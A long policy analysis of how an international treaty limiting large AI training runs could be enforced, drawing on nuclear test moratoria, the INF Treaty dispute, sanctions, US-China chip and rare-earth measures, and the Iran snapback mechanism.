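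The Soviet Union never resumed atmospheric testing, even after the American program to stay ready for it ended, so fear of an American resumption was probably not what held it back. Both countries could learn most of what they wanted from underground tests. The American government therefore lost little by letting its readiness lapse, but it would have been less prepared to respond if Moscow had broken the treaty.

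Ogle's colleagues concluded that essential people and equipment stay available only if they have useful, closely related work. These colleagues were weapons testers who opposed a complete ban, so the conclusion favored their position, but experience in both Nevada and the Pacific supports it. In 1978 President Carter applied the same idea when he decided that any complete test ban should last only a limited time and allow very small nuclear explosions.

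### From months to years

The United States stopped atmospheric nuclear tests in 1962 and underground tests in 1992. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) explains that a 1992 law banned American tests after September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. India and Pakistan did so in 1998, which lifted the ban, but the United States kept to its moratorium and did not resume testing.

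A 1993 directive from President Clinton required the government to be able to resume nuclear testing within 24 to 36 months. Some experts thought this too slow. According to the American Institute of Physics, a 2002 panel recommended three months to a year, depending on the test. The Arms Control Association reported that the Energy Department preferred 18 months. Congress required an 18-month capability by October 2006, but let the energy secretary choose a different number of months. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Test Readiness* (2011) shows that the department regained a 24-month capability by fiscal year 2006. Funding for readiness then fell, and from 2010 it had no separate budget.

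How long a restart takes also depends on its purpose:

| Purpose of the test | Time needed, as estimated in 2011 |
|---|---|
| Political signal, with minimal instruments | 6–10 months |
| Solving a complex problem with an existing weapon | 24–36 months |
| Developing a new capability | Up to 60 months |

The shortest estimate assumed that the president would declare an emergency and waive safety and environmental rules. A treaty with Moscow also requires 200 days' notice of a test. So the United States could respond to a foreign test with its own fairly soon, but it would need years to restore a useful testing program.

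On October 30, 2025, President Trump said the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Since 2019 the State Department has accused Russia of experiments that produced a small nuclear yield, and it has voiced vaguer concerns about China. Days after Trump's statement, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned American tests would not include nuclear explosions. In mid-December the Congressional Research Service wrote that it was still unclear what would change. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on June 22, 2020. China denied it, and the organization that monitors for nuclear tests said its network had detected no such explosion.

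Vladimir Putin had already promised to respond in kind if others tested nuclear weapons. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argued that an American restart would let Russia and China catch up, because the United States had learned more from its 1,054 tests and had better computers. If he is right, resuming tests would benefit the countries it was meant to punish. The reverse might be true under an AI treaty, since the country with more chips would gain more from an open race. That country could then credibly threaten to resume, but its rival could not.

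### Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. In the late 2000s Russia began testing a new cruise missile, the 9M729. Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained in November 2018 how Russia had tried to hide the violation. The treaty allowed each side to test air- and sea-launched missiles from a fixed launcher on land. Russia flew the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile one. Either test alone might have looked legal, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

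The Obama administration raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014. Russia denied it and made its own accusations, including that American missile-defense launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. The United States kept talking and did not start work on a matching missile. By early 2017 Russia was deploying the 9M729.

In December 2017 the Trump administration announced that it would begin research on an American counterpart and stop if Russia returned to compliance. This was legal because the treaty banned flight tests and production but not research. Congress authorized $58 million for the research and other responses. The administration also restricted exports to two companies involved in the Russian program.

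Russia did not give up the 9M729 missile. In October 2018 Trump said that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, and in December his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, declared a material breach and gave Russia 60 days to comply. In January Russian officers displayed a missile canister and claimed that the missile could fly only 480 km. On February 2, 2019, the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended its own obligations. The treaty ended on August 2. Sixteen days later the United States fired a cruise missile more than 500 km from a launcher on an island off California.

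The test came quickly because it used an existing naval missile, the Tomahawk. Building a usable force took much longer, and the United States first sent a ground launcher for such missiles abroad in April 2024, to the Philippines.

None of this appears to have improved Russia's conduct. It deployed more of the missiles while the Americans did their research. After the treaty ended, Putin offered not to deploy such missiles where the United States did not, but NATO governments dismissed the offer because the 9M729 was already in place. In August 2025 Russia dropped its self-imposed limit, citing American deployments. Two months later Ukraine's foreign minister confirmed to Reuters that Russia had used the 9M729 against his country, and another senior Ukrainian official said there had been 23 launches since August.

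The threat to resume was weak. Russian leaders had complained for years that the treaty denied them missiles that their neighbors could have, so they may not have minded losing it. The United States already had similar missiles on ships and aircraft, and would have needed allies to host new ones on land. Trump also wanted to be free to match China's missiles, so Moscow had reason to think he would leave the treaty whatever Russia did. American research began more than three years after the public accusation, by which time Russia had already built the weapon.

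An earlier case suggests that the threat can work. In 1983 the United States began deploying missiles in Western Europe in response to new Soviet ones. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks, but it returned in 1985 and accepted the INF Treaty in 1987. Gorbachev's wider aims also mattered, but Soviet leaders greatly feared the American Pershing II, which could reach their territory within minutes. Russia had less reason to fear the American response in 2017, which was only missile research.

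### What an AI reserve would contain

No country has built a reserve for restarting AI development, so its value is a matter of arithmetic and analogy. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP but lets each country keep 100,000 H100-class chips under seal, with the other side's cameras watching. In a large training run, each chip might perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The reserve could then match the cold store's illegal run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in

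3 × 10^25 / (10^5 × 4 × 10^14) = 7.5 × 10^5 seconds

or about nine days. The cold store, with a fifth as many chips, took six weeks.

Most of the delay would come before the run began. Engineers would have to power up the chips, replace any that had failed and test the network that links them. If the chips were in a working data center, this might take a few weeks. If they were in a warehouse and the country had to find a building and a power supply for them, it could take a year or more.

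A sealed reserve would also be expensive. At $30,000 each, 100,000 chips cost $3 billion, and they would soon be out of date. If new chips double in speed every two years, a four-year-old reserve would have a quarter of the computing power of the same number of new chips. Legislators would question buying replacements for chips that nobody used, and they might cut the funding, as their predecessors did with Safeguard C.

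Leaving the chips at work on permitted jobs, such as answering customers' questions with existing models, would cost less. Staff would run them every day and could quickly switch them to a forbidden job. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (April 2025) considers an agreement like this, in which chips report what they are doing but do not block anything. Under it, other states would respond to a violation through other channels, "likely including ceasing to verify and comply themselves".

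The same paper considers chips that refuse forbidden jobs until the members jointly approve new rules. These locks would make cheating harder but would also slow the response. A violator that had secretly found a way around them could train at once, while its victim was still trying to unlock its own chips. The paper therefore judges the agreement without locks likely to be more stable, provided that verification works.

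Skilled staff would be easier to keep than they were in nuclear testing, because researchers could go on training models below the limit. Running 100,000 chips together for days without a serious failure is a rarer skill, and the treaty could allow drills to preserve it. A one-day drill on the full reserve would use about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the limit. Inspectors would have to make sure that the model was deleted after each drill. Otherwise a country could continue the same training run from one drill to the next and pass the limit on the third.

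A country could also store a partly trained model, tested code and prepared data, so that it would not have to start from scratch. It would need to update them as methods improved and guard them well, since a thief could copy the model without access to the chips.

### Threatening a danger to oneself

Many people support an AI treaty because they think an unrestricted race could end in catastrophe for everyone. If they are right, a government that threatens to resume the forbidden activity is threatening itself as well as the violator.

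The hardware paper treats this danger as a reason for both sides to comply. In its model, keeping the treaty is worth 1 to each side, winning the race is worth W, and losing it is worth nothing, the same as a catastrophe. If one side cheats, the other always joins the race. Let D be the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and Q the chance that the first to cheat wins if it does not. Cheating does not pay as long as

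W × (1 − D) × Q < 1

If W is 1.5 and D is 0.1, a country should cheat only if it puts its chance of winning above 74 percent. If D is more than one in three, cheating does not pay even for a country certain to win. (The paper gives 1/W as the level of danger above which this holds, but its own condition implies 1 − 1/W.)

This answer assumes that the injured side would join the race, which is the point in dispute. In the model it always would, because defeat is as bad as catastrophe and it has nothing more to lose. The paper concedes that real governments would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by machines.

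Suppose instead that defeat is worth 0.5. A violator racing alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, which has a 10 percent chance. If the injured side also races, the violator wins 70 percent of the races that avoid catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe, D, may be higher because both sides are in a hurry. For the injured side, holding back is worth 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, and racing is worth (1 − D) × (0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 0.8 × (1 − D).

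| Chance of catastrophe if both race (D) | Value of racing to the injured side | Its better choice | Value of cheating to the violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.72 | Race | 1.08 |
| 30% | 0.56 | Race | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.40 | Hold back | 1.35 |

Since the treaty is worth 1, the threat deters only in the middle row. When D is 10 percent, the race is not dangerous enough to deter the violator. When D is 50 percent, the injured side would do better to accept defeat than to race, and a violator that knows this can cheat safely. With these invented numbers, the threat works when D is between about 17 and 44 percent. As both governments become more convinced that a race would be fatal, they can rely less on threatening one.

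A violator could not be sure that its rival would reason this way. Kennedy resumed atmospheric tests even though the fallout endangered Americans too and his own White House had called the nuclear stockpile adequate. An American president who learned of a secret Chinese training run would face similar pressure to resume, not least from AI companies. But fallout was a far smaller danger than the one many supporters of an AI treaty fear, so the precedent is only modest evidence that a threat to resume would be credible.

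The injured government could make its threat more believable by threatening a more limited response. It might match the violator's training run once, openly and with safety tests, and then stop. It might use its sealed chips only to run existing models, for instance to defend its computer networks. Under Daley's proposed treaty, which allows training runs of any size if states declare them, it could stop declaring its own. Each option would be safer than an unlimited race but would close less of the violator's lead.

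### A reserve that helps a violator

A country that could resume the forbidden activity within weeks in response to a violation could also break the treaty that quickly itself. The hardware paper warns that if an agreement without locks collapsed, both sides could immediately use large numbers of chips for forbidden work, and the resulting race might be faster and more dangerous than the one the treaty had stopped.

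How much a country would gain by breaking out first depends on how fast the other side could restart. Suppose broken seals raise an alarm within a day, both countries need 30 days to restart, and the other country decides to restart as soon as it learns of the breach. The first to break its seals then gains a lead of at most one day. If its rival has let its reserve decay and needs 180 days, the lead grows to up to 151 days. A treaty that gave both countries equal reserves could therefore become unstable if only one of them paid to maintain its share. Drills observed by both sides would show each government whether the other could restart as fast as it claimed, and whether its own reserve was falling behind.

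Cameras on the chips would not reveal every preparation. A government could secretly assemble its staff, data and code before it touched the seals, much as the Soviet Union prepared in secret before September 1961. It might then need five days to restart instead of 30, which would increase its lead to 26 days. The parties could prevent such a quick start by storing the chips separately from the equipment that connects them, so that restarting would take several weeks of visible work. The ABM Treaty's rule on radars was also meant to give warning.

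That delay would slow an honest government as well. A secret violator like the one with the cold store would not need the reserve for its first training run, and would already have its model when the injured side began moving equipment. The parties would therefore have to decide whether they feared a sudden breakout more, which favors a long restart time, or a hidden data center, which favors a short one.

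## Economic interdependence and the cost of punishing a major AI power

A government that is afraid of restarting an AI race might punish a violator through trade instead, by denying it chips, customers or finance. But the United States and China buy so much from each other that either would also hurt itself by restricting trade with the other. In the autumn of 2025 each restricted exports that the other needed, and within about a month both had backed down.

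### Self-deterrence and fear of retaliation

Self-deterrence means holding back from a punishment because the punishment itself would hurt the punisher too much. With fear of retaliation, the harm would come from the target's response. If Washington bans chip sales to China, Nvidia loses its Chinese customers even if Beijing does nothing. If Beijing then stops exporting rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, that is retaliation. A government can reduce self-inflicted harm by compensating its companies or finding them other customers, while stockpiles help more against retaliation.

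Most decisions about whether to punish a major economic power involve both the trade a government hopes to gain and the retaliation it risks. In November 2026 Trump put off tougher limits on chip sales before he flew to Shenzhen. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes his explanation: "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." He wanted China to buy more American farm goods, and he knew that Beijing could resume its restrictions on rare earths.

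A government will carry out a penalty only if

V > L + H

where V is the value it puts on enforcing the treaty, L is the loss that the penalty causes at home, and H is the expected harm from retaliation (its likelihood times the damage). V includes the hope of deterring the next violation as well as reversing this one. A leader who thinks the violator will keep its new model whatever happens may put V quite low.

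In an example with invented numbers, China gains 100 from a secret training run and keeps 60 of that even if punished. The chance of detection is 0.9. The United States values enforcement at 50, and for each point of harm it does to China, it loses 0.3 at home and expects to lose another 0.5 to retaliation. China knows all these numbers.

| Penalty for China | American loss at home | Expected retaliation | Would Washington impose it? | Value of cheating if the penalty always followed detection | Value of cheating in practice |
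|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 10 | Yes | 46 | 46 |
| 60 | 18 | 30 | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| 75 | 22.5 | 37.5 | No | −3.5 | 100 |
| 150 | 45 | 75 | No | −71 | 100 |

The penalty has to exceed about 71 to deter a violation, but Washington will not impose one above 62.5, so it will not impose any penalty large enough to deter.

Fairly small changes would close the gap. If American stockpiles reduced expected retaliation from 0.5 to 0.35 for each point of harm, a penalty of 75 would do 48.75 points of harm to the United States, which would then be willing to impose it. The United States would also be willing if expected retaliation stayed at 0.5 but it valued enforcement at 65 instead of 50.

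### Why rivals impose sanctions and gain little

In these figures each government cares only about its own losses, but rivals also care about who loses more. In *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, Drezner (1998) argued that this concern makes a government willing to sanction a country even at some cost to itself if it expects many future disputes with that country, but also makes the target concede less, because it expects the same disputes. Allies rarely sanction each other unless the cost is small, but when they do, they often get what they want. Drezner's statistical tests supported this. In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) he added case studies, including Russia's dealings with its newly independent neighbors and American efforts to stop nuclear weapons spreading in Korea.

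As a simplified example, suppose a sanction costs the sender 10 and the target 30. If neither cares about the other's gains or losses, the sender has no reason to impose the sanction for its own sake, and the target would concede anything worth less than 30 to avoid it. If instead each counts half of the other's loss as its own gain, and half of the other's gain as its own loss, the sanction is worth 5 to the sender even if it wins no concession (half of 30, minus 10). The target's loss from the sanction falls to 25 (30, minus half of 10), and any concession hurts it 50% more because its rival benefits, so it will concede no more than about 17.

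Under an AI treaty between Washington and Beijing, deterring a violation would be easier than getting a violator to return to compliance. Deterrence only requires a potential violator to expect a loss larger than its gain, and rivals are readier than allies to inflict losses. The record of sanctions may also understate how well they work, because a target that is going to give in often does so when threatened, before anyone imposes a penalty.

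Some countries can inflict economic losses at far lower cost to themselves than others can. "Weaponized Interdependence" (Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, 2019) explains why. Payments, data and manufacturing tend to depend on a few central points, and a government with legal power over one of these can watch what its rivals do there or cut them off. In 2012, for example, the European Union made SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between the world's banks, disconnect Iranian banks. Controlling such a point lets a government do more harm to its target for the same cost to itself, but each use gives other countries a reason to find a way around it.

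### Carter's grain embargo

On January 4, 1980, President Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union to punish it for invading Afghanistan, although the United States had no chokepoint in the grain trade. He blocked the sale of 17 million tons that the Soviet Union had expected to buy, but let another 8 million tons go ahead because a 1975 agreement obliged the United States to supply it.

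Argentina refused to join the 1980 American grain embargo against the Soviet Union and sold much of its harvest to Moscow at higher prices. American officials had expected the Soviet Union to import about 37 million tons of grain in the year to June 1980, and it still obtained about 31 million. Companies and governments often undercut sanctions this way. The political scientist Bryan Early points out that harsher sanctions increase the profit from trading with the target.

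Reagan campaigned against the grain embargo and lifted it on April 24, 1981, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan. He said it had unfairly singled out American farmers. Moscow had hardly needed to retaliate, because the pressure to end the embargo came from within the United States. Self-deterrence did not stop the United States from imposing the embargo, but it led the country to lift it in less than 16 months. A government considering violating an AI treaty would therefore want to estimate how long its rival could sustain a punishment, as well as whether it would impose one.

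### Europe and Russian gas

After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the European Union first imposed travel bans and asset freezes. It restricted arms sales, lending to Russian state banks and equipment for difficult oil projects only after Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was shot down in July, killing 298 people. It did not restrict gas imports, since Russia supplied about a third of the gas Europe used. In 2015 European companies agreed to help build Nord Stream 2, another gas pipeline from Russia to Germany. By 2021 Russia provided about 45 percent of the EU's gas imports.

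American and European officials warned Vladimir Putin in late 2021 that a wider invasion of Ukraine would bring much harsher sanctions. He invaded in February 2022, and this time they paid a high price to punish him. Within days, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. The EU banned Russian coal in August and most seaborne crude oil in December. It did not ban pipeline gas then, but Russia cut off most of the supply itself. European gas prices rose above €300 per megawatt-hour in August, more than ten times their usual pre-crisis level. The Brussels research institute Bruegel estimated that by early 2023 EU governments had set aside around €650 billion to protect households and companies.

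The 2022 sanctions on Russia are the best evidence that rich countries will sometimes impose penalties that are expensive for themselves. But this willingness became clear only after the invasion, too late to deter it. Putin had seen Europe respond cautiously in 2014 and then buy more Russian gas, so he had reason to doubt the warnings of sanctions. He may also have expected to win so quickly that sanctions would not last.

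Europe was also reacting to a large war on its border, with pictures of ruined cities on television every night. A secret training run would produce nothing comparable, at least at first, so voters might not come to value enforcement as much.

### The clash over chips and rare earths

In 2025 the United States and China tested their power over each other's industries. They used many of the measures they might use after a violation of an AI treaty, although neither was enforcing a treaty at the time.

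In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for wider American chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring licenses to export certain rare earths and the magnets made from them. A shortage of magnets forced Ford to close a Chicago plant for a week in May. Washington responded by blocking sales of chip design software to China. In July, once rare earth shipments were recovering, Washington lifted that restriction and let Nvidia resume selling the H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market.

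The second round began on September 29, when the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. On October 9 China announced that foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths would need its permission. It would decide case by case whether to allow materials for advanced chips and for AI with possible military uses. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. On October 30 he and Xi met in South Korea and agreed to a truce.

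| What the United States withdrew | What China withdrew |
|---|---|
| The ownership rule, for one year from November 10 | The October rare earth controls, for one year |
| The threatened 100 percent tariff | Investigations of American chip companies |
| Some existing tariffs, for another year | Some earlier mineral restrictions, by promising general export licenses |

DLA Piper's *US trade deal with China update* (2025) gives the dates for the ownership rule. The other details come from the American announcement, as Fortune (2025) and the South China Morning Post reported it. The White House claimed in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) that China would "effectively eliminate" its controls on rare earths, but China kept the power to restore them. In November 2026 it extended its suspension of the controls by only two months, as Fitzgerald (2026)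 reported in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*.

China's mineral controls helped make Washington back down, according to The Straits Times, so fear of further harm from China probably mattered more here than self-deterrence. Beijing gave up its newest measures too, which suggests that the dispute was also hurting China. Each government learned that the other could hurt it badly and would probably prefer to stop within weeks. That may help keep trade stable, but it makes each side's threats of long punishment less credible.

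### American chip sales by late 2026

The truce led to more American chip sales. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much better chip than the H20. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January. Exports to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia shipped to American customers, an outside laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and chips passing through the country faced a 25 percent tariff. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the official in charge of export controls pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

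By May 2026 the department had approved licenses for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, although the records do not confirm any deliveries (EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026)). Beijing was the more reluctant side. It admitted the first H200s only in August (James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026)) and required companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them without saying why (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)).

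The American rule of November 16 targeted rented computing. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company more than 12 million units of processing performance, roughly what 760 H100 chips provide. Foreign data centers supply about 30 percent of the AI computing available to Chinese companies, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over*. Tencent said the rule could delay a future model, and Alibaba said it might build fewer data centers.

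The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Nvidia replied that revenue would not suffer, because other customers were already waiting for its chips (The Vanguard's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)). If Nvidia is right, punishing China costs the United States less during a chip shortage, when other customers will buy the chips that China cannot, and would cost much more in a slump.

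China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures, but on November 24 it extended its suspension of the minerals ban to January 27, 2027. A new American restriction therefore does not always bring immediate retaliation. Beijing may have been waiting to see how strictly Washington enforced the rule.

Divisions within Washington make its next step hard to predict. Business figures close to Trump want to sell China good chips so that it has less reason to develop its own, while many in Congress want to cut off its supply (Zengerle and Lewis, *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China's chip access*). The Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS) issued the November rule but announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it (BIS 2026). In December, senators of both parties pressed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to explain how advanced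 Nvidia chips had reached China (Los Angeles Times, *Frustration mounts on Capitol Hill*, 2026). A research economist told CNA that Beijing did not really know whom it could talk to. Under a treaty, a would-be violator would have to guess which of these camps would decide the response.

### Who could hurt whom

| Source of pressure | Who could use it | Who would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States | Chinese AI companies, and Nvidia and AMD if they lacked other buyers |
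| Fabrication in Taiwan | United States through export rules, China through a blockade | Under export rules, mainly China; under a blockade, both countries |
| Lithography and other chipmaking machines | The Netherlands and Japan, under American pressure | Chinese chipmakers, and the companies that sell to them |
| Rare earths, gallium and graphite | China | American makers of chips, cars and weapons, and Chinese exporters |
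| Access to markets | Both countries | Exporters and consumers in both |

Chip supply is the main American advantage. Nvidia had 55 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, already uses 98 percent of its capacity, and some buyers must wait more than a year for the newest Chinese chips. Huawei can make up for weaker chips by linking many of them together, but this takes more chips, which are already scarce.

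Restrictions on lithography would work more slowly. China could keep using the machines it already has, so a ban would reduce its future chip supply more than its present one. The United States would also need the Dutch and Japanese governments to share the cost, because their companies make much of the equipment. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would press them to do so. One analyst told CNA that Beijing would probably treat the bill as a "pretty big red line".

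China's advantage is earlier in the supply chain, in raw materials. It produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80 percent of natural graphite and 36 percent of mined antimony. Mines and refineries outside China could replace much of this supply, but they take years to build. Blockading Taiwan would be far more drastic, and would also cut off chips that Chinese manufacturers need.

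Punishing a major AI power could also cause stock market losses that neither government fully controls. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value on one day in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. In April 2025, Trump paused most of his new tariffs a week after announcing them, partly because share and bond prices were falling. A penalty that threatened the supply of chips or magnets would hurt many of the companies whose shares have risen on expectations of AI spending. American savers own much of that stock, so the fear of market losses probably deters Washington more than Beijing. China's leaders worry about factory jobs, but they do not face elections.

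### Reasons to expect a stronger response

A government might still punish an AI violation even if doing so were expensive. If American leaders believed that a secret Chinese model threatened the country's survival, they could consider enforcement far more important than any loss in trade, as European governments did after 2022. Chinese leaders might feel the same about a secret American model. But to deter a violation, either government would have to convince the other beforehand that it would accept the losses. Building stockpiles and compensation funds would be better evidence than a speech, because a government that did not expect to use them would have little reason to pay for them.

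Dependence also gives the punishing state something to withhold. This supports the business camp in Washington, because China has more to lose from breaking a treaty if its AI industry runs on American chips than if it has learned to do without them. But Beijing knows this too, and avoiding such dependence is one reason for it to leave 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. A Chinese government adviser told The Straits Times that his side saw the American curbs as "giving us a window period to grow ourselves". A state that meant to break a treaty would probably use such a period to make itself less vulnerable to punishment.

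Imposing the penalty in smaller steps may solve the problem in the earlier example, where Washington would not impose a penalty of 75 because it would cost Washington 60 and enforcement was worth only 50. Suppose Washington imposes the penalty in five steps of 15, each costing it 12. If it thinks each time that one more step might bring China back into compliance, it may take all five. Cheating is no longer worthwhile if Beijing expects all five steps, but Beijing would still gain 37 by cheating if it expects Washington to stop after two. Gradual penalties also give the target time to adapt, and in 2025 they led to countermeasures that quickly raised the cost for both sides.

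Suspending market access, as Daley suggests, would be such a step, and it is easier to reverse than most penalties. It would hurt only if the violator valued the access it stood to lose. A treaty could provide such access by allowing China a yearly quota of advanced chips, with deliveries stopping after a serious violation. Chips already in China would keep working, however, so the penalty would affect only future supply. Suspending access to rented computing would work better, because the owner of a foreign data center can cut off a customer the same day. The November rule already restricts most of that access, so the United States would first have to restore some of it.

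## Penalties agreed in advance and triggered automatically

Even if a treaty gave China a yearly quota of chips, Washington would still have to decide after a violation whether to stop deliveries, while Nvidia and investors watched. Precommitment means fixing the response before any violation, so that it does not depend on a government's resolve afterwards. It is useful when a government wants to threaten a penalty it would rather not carry out.

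In the earlier example, Washington would not impose the penalty of 75 needed to deter China, because it would lose 60 to gain 50. Suppose that Congress writes the penalty into law when it approves the treaty, and that stopping it would cost the president S in votes, time and embarrassment. Washington then lets the penalty go ahead if

V + S > L + H

Any S above 10 is enough to make backing down hurt the United States more than imposing the penalty, which hurts it as much as before. If Beijing believes the United States would therefore impose the penalty, the value of cheating drops from 100 to −3.5.

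Governments can commit themselves in three ways, and each leaves different decisions open:

- A listed scale matches types of violation to consequences, as in Daley's proposed treaty. It would have spared Reagan's advisers their late search for a response to the Krasnoyarsk radar, but somebody still has to choose to apply it.
- A default takes effect unless somebody stops it. Once a government has set it off, delay and disagreement favor the penalty. Snapback, a rule that restores suspended penalties unless a new decision stops them, is a default.
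- A technical mechanism carries out the penalty itself, as when a chip stops working because its permission has run out. No official has to give an order at the time, though people still decide beforehand what will set it off.

### How the Iran deal got around the veto

Between 2006 and 2010 the UN Security Council passed six resolutions on Iran's nuclear program, several of which imposed sanctions. On July 14, 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union to limit the program in return for sanctions relief. The American ambassador said Iran would cut its centrifuges by two-thirds and its enriched uranium by 98 percent, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

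If Iran cheated later, Russia or China could veto new sanctions. Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously on July 20, dealt with this by bringing the old sanctions back unless the Council passed a new resolution to continue the relief. As UN News (2025) explains, any party to the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance", and the Council then had to vote within 30 days. Russia could not use its veto to keep the sanctions off, because vetoing the new resolution would only have helped to end the relief. The United States, Britain or France could each end the relief alone by vetoing it.

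The government that gave notice did not have to prove its case. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* quotes Britain's representative as saying that a party only had to notify the Council of an issue it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". In the terms used above for AI treaties, one government's formal acknowledgement was enough to bring a response, without separate attribution.

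### The attempt of 2020

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the agreed limits the next year. In August 2020 the United States asked the Security Council to extend an arms embargo on Iran that was about to expire, and only the Dominican Republic voted with it. Six days later, on August 20, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo delivered letters that he claimed triggered snapback.

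Thirteen of the Council's 15 members replied that the United States had lost this right when it left the deal. On August 25 Indonesia's ambassador, who was presiding, said he could take no further action without consensus, according to Security Council Report's *September 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020). Niger, which presided in September, took the same position, according to The Jakarta Post's *New UN council president stands by dismissal of US sanctions move* (2020). Washington announced that the sanctions had returned, but almost no other government acted on the announcement. The penalty was automatic once an entitled country started the process, but the resolution had not settled whether a country that had left the deal could still start it.

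### The European trigger of 2025

Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the deal. The French representative told the Council that Iran had been departing from its commitments since 2019 and had exceeded every limit. Yet the three governments did not give notice until August 28, 2025, about seven weeks before their power to do so expired. By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

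The Europeans offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran met its obligations to inspectors, dealt with its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States (Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). Iran signed a new agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency in September, but the Europeans considered it insufficient. On September 19 a resolution to continue the sanctions relief received four votes in favor, nine against and two abstentions, so it failed without a veto. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension also received only four votes. The sanctions returned on September 27, six years after Iran began to exceed the limits but only 30 days after the Europeans' letter.

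### What Russia and China could still block

Russia and China do not recognize the snapback. They argue that the Europeans had no right to trigger it and that all the sanctions ended for good on October 18, 2025, when Resolution 2231 was due to expire. The UN Secretariat took the opposite view and restored the sanctions list to its website.

The resolution had removed the need for a vote to bring the sanctions back, but running them took further decisions. A committee of Council members oversees the sanctions, helped by a panel of experts who report on violations. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes how Russia and China left the committee without a chair, refused in April to let the United States update the sanctions list, and rejected the proposed experts. They could not stop the Council from discussing the subject, since no country can veto the agenda.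 But on September 17, 2026, they vetoed an American resolution to extend the expert panel's mandate by a year. Eleven members voted for it, according to Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026).

The United States told the General Assembly in October that Russia had sent Iran fighter aircraft and armored vehicles in late 2025. No UN expert panel was at work to check the charge. *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (The National, 2026) reports that the United States now plans a monitoring group outside the UN. Such a group could publish evidence, but Russia and China would be free to ignore it, as they already ignore the sanctions.

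### What snapback had achieved by October 2026

Iran's economy collapsed in the year after the sanctions returned. Annual inflation reached 90 percent in September 2026, according to Infobae's *El bloqueo estadounidense está desequilibrando la economía de Irán* (2026). Infobae's *El régimen de Irán empieza a sentir los efectos de la presión* (2026) puts oil shipments that month at about 260,000 barrels a day, down from 1.7 million the year before.

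Snapback probably caused little of this. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and American warships then blockaded Iranian ports. The UN measures that snapback restored freeze some Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals and restrict the missile program, but they do not prohibit buying Iran's oil. Nobody can reliably separate their effect from the effects of the war, the blockade and American sanctions.

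Snapback did not bring Iran back into compliance either. Iran said it would suspend its new agreement with the inspectors once the sanctions returned. As of September 2026, the inspectors had been unable since the strikes of June 2025 to verify Iran's stock of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade.

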